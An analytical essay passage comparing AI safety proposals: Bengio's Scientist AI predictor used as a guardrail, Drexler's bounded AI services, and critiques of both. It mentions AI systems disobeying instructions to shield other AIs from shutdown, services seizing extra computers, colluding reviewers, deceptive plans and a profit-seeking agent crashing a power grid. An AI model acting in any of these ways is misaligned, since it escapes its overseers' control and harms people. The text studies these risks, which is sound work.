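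But a system can represent a plan without adopting its goal, just as a historian can reconstruct a general's campaign without wanting to win the war. This distinction matters less once somebody lets an imitator act, because a faithful copy of the general would issue the general's orders. The safety of imitation then depends on whom the system copies and how well it copies them in situations its training data doesn't cover.

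Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, so they offer a partial test. Ngo took GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as some evidence that a system could reason in many areas without being very agentic. GPT-3 did not stay on task over longer stretches. Yudkowsky attributed its abilities to a huge number of shallow patterns and doubted that more such patterns would lead to general intelligence. He also thought that predicting text did not avoid the problem if the text itself contained the agentic reasoning that made it useful.

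Newer models plan far better, but reinforcement learning may account for much of the improvement. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks imitation contributes unwanted goals too. In a 2026 interview with the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he cited tests in which AI systems disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain as a way of earning reward, but considers protecting others like oneself very human. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was more worried about the training that deliberately turns models into agents.

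Language models therefore support Arbital's claim that a good imitator must be able to represent planning. The evidence that they also take on the motives of the planners they imitate is weaker. A model might protect another AI because stories in its training data end with one AI protecting another, without forecasting what this would achieve.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which is trained to explain what people say instead of imitating them. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Researchers could consult it, or use it as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from another AI's proposed action and blocks the action if that risk is too high.

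The system would train on much the same data as a language model, but with different labels. If someone writes that the Earth is flat, the data is labelled to show only that a person made this claim. The system must then estimate whether the Earth is flat as one possible explanation for the claim, alongside others such as the writer belonging to a group that believes it. Users would ask questions in the form reserved for facts and should then get the system's own estimate, whereas an ordinary language model tends to give what a person would say.

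To guard against hidden goals, Bengio and colleagues keep the training objective independent of the system's effects on the world. They also suggest asking the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence, much as Armstrong and O'Rourke do. An election forecast would then leave out its own effect on voters.

In July 2026 LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the idea, published a mathematical argument for it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The argument requires "consequence-invariant" training, which never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. Even choosing between saved versions of the predictor by how accurate they proved in use would break this rule. The predictor may forecast the consequences of its own answers, but training must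 not favour it for bringing them about.

Their main result limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause a specified harm too often even behind the guardrail:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialized predictors by how far their answers deviate from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because a serious harm would require false reassurances that fit together across many questions. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that points towards the harm.

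Arbital's argument bears on the proof at the second expectation. The groups contain predictors that deviate equally from the ideal, so objecting that training finds capable predictors, which are also rare, isn't enough. The objection holds only if training favours, among equally accurate predictors, some that reach their accuracy through an internal planner with its own aims. Yudkowsky worries that strong optimization might do this. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect otherwise, but the bound assumes a limit on C.

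They acknowledge other gaps. They specify what relabelling the data must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. They don't rule out a hidden optimizer inside the network, though they argue that it would have to either show up in the system's explanations or produce a sustained, rare and disadvantageous pattern of errors. Their guarantee also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build around the predictor.

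Bengio now wants to build such agents. He told 80,000 Hours that one could ask the predictor how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal safely, and choose actions accordingly. This closely resembles Karnofsky's loop, except that the system carries out the chosen action instead of reporting it. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which an external program might propose installing a software patch and the predictor forecasts the consequences. As Arbital predicts, consequentialism has moved to another part of the system, but that part is code people can inspect. The remaining danger is that a capable agent will find actions whose harm the predictor underestimates. Bengio proposes training the agent and the predictor in one network and rejecting actions when the harm estimate is uncertain.

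Critics doubt that the line between predicting and acting is clear. In the comments on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one observes that a program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the moves it rates highest. A defender replies that an agent's outputs are dangerous because it selects them to cause an outcome, and would select different ones if people changed how they responded. A true answer stays the same however people plan to use it, except when the answer affects its own truth. Another commenter asks what happens if people request code for a robot and install it. The defender's distinction still holds in this case, but the robot may still be dangerous.

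*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the similar problem that a correct answer about how to cure cancer might include building an agent to do it. It also argues that science requires experiments, because passive data often can't distinguish a cause from a correlation, and that laboratories which let their AI explore will stay ahead. Bengio and colleagues propose using the predictor's probabilities to design experiments and adding the results to a later training run. The system would then get evidence from interventions without being rewarded for their outcomes, but it might learn more slowly than an agent that experiments continuously.

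Bengio doesn't expect the training to cost much more than current methods, since it can use the same kinds of neural network. Using the system only as a monitor would roughly double the computing cost, because a company would have to train two models of similar ability. He plans to start with small or fine-tuned models that probably won't meet all the conditions of the proof, to test whether they become more honest without losing capability.

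## Drexler's alternative of many services with bounded tasks

Tools, oracles and imitators all limit what a single powerful system does with its output. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, questions whether anyone needs a single powerful system. His 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute describes a model called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which general capability comes from many AI services that each perform particular tasks, and agents are optional products.

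### General capability without a general agent

No set of services covers every task in advance, so the set has to include a service that develops new services. Suppose a hospital wants software that predicts which patients will miss appointments, but nobody sells it. One service could ask the staff what they need, others could design, train and test a model, and another could monitor it in use. If services can do this for any task, together they are as general as a single system that can learn any task.

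The same process could speed up AI research, which already consists of many separate tasks, such as searching for better network designs. Developers can automate these tasks one at a time. AI technology could then improve faster and faster without any system modifying itself, whereas stories about runaway AI often feature an agent that rewrites its own code. Drexler adds that a system capable of improving itself would have to be good at AI development before it was good at seizing power, so developers could put that skill to ordinary use first.

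Drexler's services still use search. In his design for an engineering service, one component discusses the customer's request and another turns it into a technical specification. The core of the system then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. This is consequentialist cognition by Arbital's definition, because the system selects a design for its predicted results. Drexler and Yudkowsky therefore agree that valuable AI will search over outcomes, but they disagree about how much of the world those outcomes have to include. In Drexler's system, no component has the task of improving itself or steering the future.

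### Narrow subjects and bounded tasks

A goal can be unsafe even when its subject is narrow. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky noting, in a conversation around 1990, that the goal of playing the best possible chess could lead a system to turn all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The goal concerns only chess, but it sets no limit on time or materials. A bounded task limits both, as well as which effects count towards success.

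A machine translation system benefits from knowing about history, chemistry, psychology and most other subjects people write about, but its task is bounded and ends when it has translated the text. Drexler argues that making such a system more intelligent would not widen its goal. He relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People usually cite the thesis to warn that a superintelligence could have terrible goals, but Drexler uses it to argue that a superintelligence could also have a goal it completes within seconds.

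A simple calculation shows what a time limit does. Suppose a program has T hours to analyse a chess position, and could spend a hours taking over other computers that would make it k times as fast. On its own machine, it completes T hours' worth of analysis. With the other computers, it completes k(T − a). The takeover is worthwhile only if:

T > ka / (k − 1).

If the takeover lasts 10 hours and doubles the program's speed, it helps only if the program has more than 20 hours, so it wouldn't help a program with one minute per move. But if the takeover lasted only 10 seconds, it would help whenever the program had more than 20 seconds. A time limit that works for a slow system can fail for a fast one, which is one reason to limit resources too.

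Ngo asked Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who published a summary of Drexler's report in 2019, whether a service would seize resources that helped it with a bounded goal. Shah said it would, and that the hope is that no service could seize and use large amounts of resources before its time ran out.

Drexler also argues that strong optimization makes a service with a bounded task safer. Engineers who optimize a race car for speed leave out seats for a busload of passengers. Similarly, developers who optimize a translator for both quality and computing cost should end up with a system that does little unrelated planning, because such planning uses computing time without improving the translation. They can strengthen this pressure by setting the training penalty for computing above its actual cost.

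But this pressure acts only against activity that doesn't help with the task. If extra machines would improve the translation within the time allowed, optimization favours taking them unless the designers have penalized their use enough, as in the earlier example of the simulation due by Friday. The safety comes mainly from the bounds, which optimization helps to enforce once someone has set them correctly. Drexler accepts this condition, and expects optimization to reduce risk when objectives are limited in space, time and scope, and the score penalizes both resource use and unintended effects.

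### An economy with tropisms

A whole economy of bounded services might still tend to preserve itself and gain resources, as the global economy already does. Drexler calls such tendencies "tropisms", after the biological term for growth in response to a stimulus, such as a plant bending towards light. Customers keep the services that work, so useful software survives. Security services protect it from tampering, research services make AI more capable, and successful services earn money that pays for more computers.

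Drexler denies that these tendencies amount to a will, because they emerge from local incentives and no agent plans the overall result. In Arbital's terms, such an economy is pseudoconsequentialist. The distinction matters for shutdown, because an agent that forecasts its own shutdown can act to prevent it, whereas a translation service that loses its customers goes out of use, although its owners may object. Drexler also considers it circular to argue that an economy of services would turn itself into an agent to gain resources, since it would already have to be an agent to have such a plan.

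However, a tropism can do harm without a will. Competition might lead companies to drop safety checks one by one, although none of them wants the result. Natural selection also had no will, yet it produced planners. Drexler doesn't claim to have ruled this out. He warns that connected services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, says that no bright line separates agents from non-agents, and calls for further study of how to avoid such behaviour.

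He also worries about people who build open-ended agents deliberately. In one example, someone gives a reinforcement-learning system access to the internet and sets it to maximize the money flowing into certain accounts. The system could bet that a share price will fall and then crash a power grid to make it fall.

### Dividing up a long project

Many of the things people want from advanced AI, unlike translation, don't come as small tasks. Drexler takes cancer research as a test case. A MIRI paper had warned that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that developers would be unlikely to train one system for the whole job. Medical research is already divided into developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, comparing proposals and allocating money. Different services could handle each part,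 and the law would still require human oversight of trials and treatments.

Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), doubts that all complex work divides neatly into separate tasks. His example is writing the comments themselves. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, drawing on conversations, essays and background knowledge, and he revised that impression as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another service that wrote the essay.

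A single AI could also contain modules, but Drexler's safety checks depend on people knowing what each module is for. Ngo observed that without that condition, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service. He expected systems that learn their own internal divisions to outperform systems with divisions people can understand, as had already happened on simpler tasks. He also thought that merging services would be efficient because many of them would need the same abilities.

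Even if every part of a project has its own service, something has to combine the services. Ngo calls this an overseer. It would need broad knowledge and superhuman planning, and it might have to run for as long as the project lasts. If it had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue it. In summary, Ngo objects that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

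Shah suggested dividing the overseer's work as well. One service would spend an hour writing a plan, and another would read it and carry out the next step. Each task is bounded, but together the two services could complete a project of any length. A commenter asked what would stop the first service from writing a plan to cure cancer that involved deceiving people or causing human extinction. Shah conceded that convergent strategies could reappear in the plan, even if the service that wrote it had no reason to pursue them. He thought they would be easier to deal with there, but said he couldn't really explain why.

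One possible reason is that people and other services can examine a written plan before anyone acts on it. Drexler proposes having several systems compete to suggest plans while others look for flaws. He argues that the systems would struggle to collude if they had different knowledge and roles and no memory of earlier rounds. This is an advantage over an agent that doesn't reveal its plan. The advantage is smaller if the reviewers can't understand the plan, which was Yudkowsky's objection to tool AI, or if someone skips the review to save time. Limiting the planner's task therefore gives more assurance about the planner's behaviour than about what its plans contain.

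### Competition from agents

Companies have reasons to skip the review. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (first published in 2016) that agents will be more economically valuable than tools and better at learning.

The economic argument is that people want results more than advice. A driver using Google Maps wants to reach the destination, preferably without driving. People also slow automated processes down. If human approval takes half the time of each financial trade, making everything else instantaneous can only double the speed. Human checks may also become less useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Gwern writes that by about 2007, the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, were increasingly deciding games.

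According to the learning argument, a system that can act can also choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves of human players. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in the human games. Gwern adds a proof that agents are at least as good as tools, because an agent can always decline to act and so can do whatever a tool does. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

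The learning argument is a weaker objection to CAIS. Many of the "actions" Gwern lists, such as choosing which part of a sentence to focus on or which images to study next, happen inside a network or during its training. A system can make these choices well without having preferences about the outside world. AlphaGo's self-play stayed within a bounded game, and Drexler expects developers to use reinforcement learning to build focused components. The economic argument applies more directly because it concerns what customers will pay for.

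Drexler answers that general agents add little value. No single task needs every ability, so customers who can buy any service they need have little reason to want all those services combined in one autonomous agent. This answer fits a hospital or an engineering firm better than it fits someone who just wants money. As one reader pointed out, an agent that earns money in any way it can, with almost no supervision, would be very valuable to its owner.

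Drexler agrees with Gwern about speed in missile defence and financial trading, but he expects people to keep control of strategy. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, which a leader can choose among quickly. Leaders can also approve rapid responses in advance, as the United States does in its nuclear strategy. He thinks leaders who gave up this authority would take on growing risks for shrinking benefits.

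The share of a project's time taken up by human decisions depends on how fast the rest of the work is. Suppose a project needs 364 days of work by AI and one day of human deliberation. Removing the human saves less than 0.3% of the time. If better AI cuts its part of the work to nine days, the same human day becomes 10% of the total. The pressure Gwern describes can therefore extend to strategic decisions, although a company might accept the extra day to avoid a ruinous mistake.

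Ngo thinks that even where speed doesn't matter, a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice. The company might then merge its AI services into one system and tell it to maximize shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

Shah thought people would stay involved in nearly all important decisions for a long time, much as he follows Google Maps but checks for closed roads. Ngo replied that this would make the AI the chief executive and the people its board of directors.

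### Language models and general agents

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023), Drexler reviewed his forecasts and concluded that his abstract model fitted events quite well, even though the technology was unlike anything he had anticipated.

Drexler thought language models supported several of his claims. They had learned a great deal about the world from text, with little or no practice at acting in it. Developers could give a general model a focused job through further training or instructions. The models could also predict what people approve of, and the 2019 report had proposed using such predictions to check other systems' plans.

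But Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and a single model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He acknowledged that this significantly, but not decisively, weakened his argument that a general agent would be too complex to be attractive. He conceded that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought and that people would probably build them, but he still knew of no persuasive argument that they were more valuable than a well-organised set of services. He also warned, as Amodei later did, that a model might adopt a power-seeking persona.

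The concession also affects Drexler's plan for dealing with dangerous agents. In the 2019 report, he expects someone to build them eventually unless others prevent it, but hopes that superintelligent services will arrive first and help people prepare defences. A commenter asked at the time why anyone would wait, when they could connect a few services into an agent as soon as the services existed. If agents are easier to build than Drexler assumed, there may be little time to prepare.

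*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* identifies foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many uses, as the main omission in Drexler's report. The report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. Yet its own translation example was a single Google network trained on 12 language pairs, which used no more parameters than a model for one pair and performed nearly as well as the best specialised models. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* still credits Drexler with foreseeing millions of AIs instead of one huge system acting as a single entity.

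In June 2020, within weeks of getting access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, someone connected it to a command line and tried to make it act autonomously. Companies later gave models access to the internet, and startups formed to build agents from them. AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?* on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

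By 2026, the leading general models routinely ran as agents, as they did in Gray Swan's cheating tests. Some also worked in teams, like the team that produced the Cohen–Lenstra proof.

This record supports Gwern's economic forecast. Companies did turn tools into agents, and Drexler underestimated the appeal of general ones. The record gives less support to the claim that learning requires agency, since models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting existing text. Reinforcement learning has since added to their abilities, which fits Gwern's account of AlphaGo.

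Ngo and Shah were largely right that broad systems that learn their own internal structure would replace many components designed by people. Shah expected people to keep using structured approaches for the hardest tasks, and to move on to harder tasks as general models caught up. Teams of AI agents working on research mathematics fit that pattern. They also resemble Drexler's picture, since several systems divide up a bounded task while a person directs the work, but the agents can all run on one general model.

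That exception weakens Drexler's claim that optimization strips out abilities a task doesn't need. In 2019 he wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. A general model that translates a letter can also write software and make long-term plans, so a lack of other abilities no longer keeps it within its task. The limits have to come from its training and from how people deploy it, including the instructions, time and permissions they give it. A customer who wants a longer project done can give it more time and broader permissions without building a new system.
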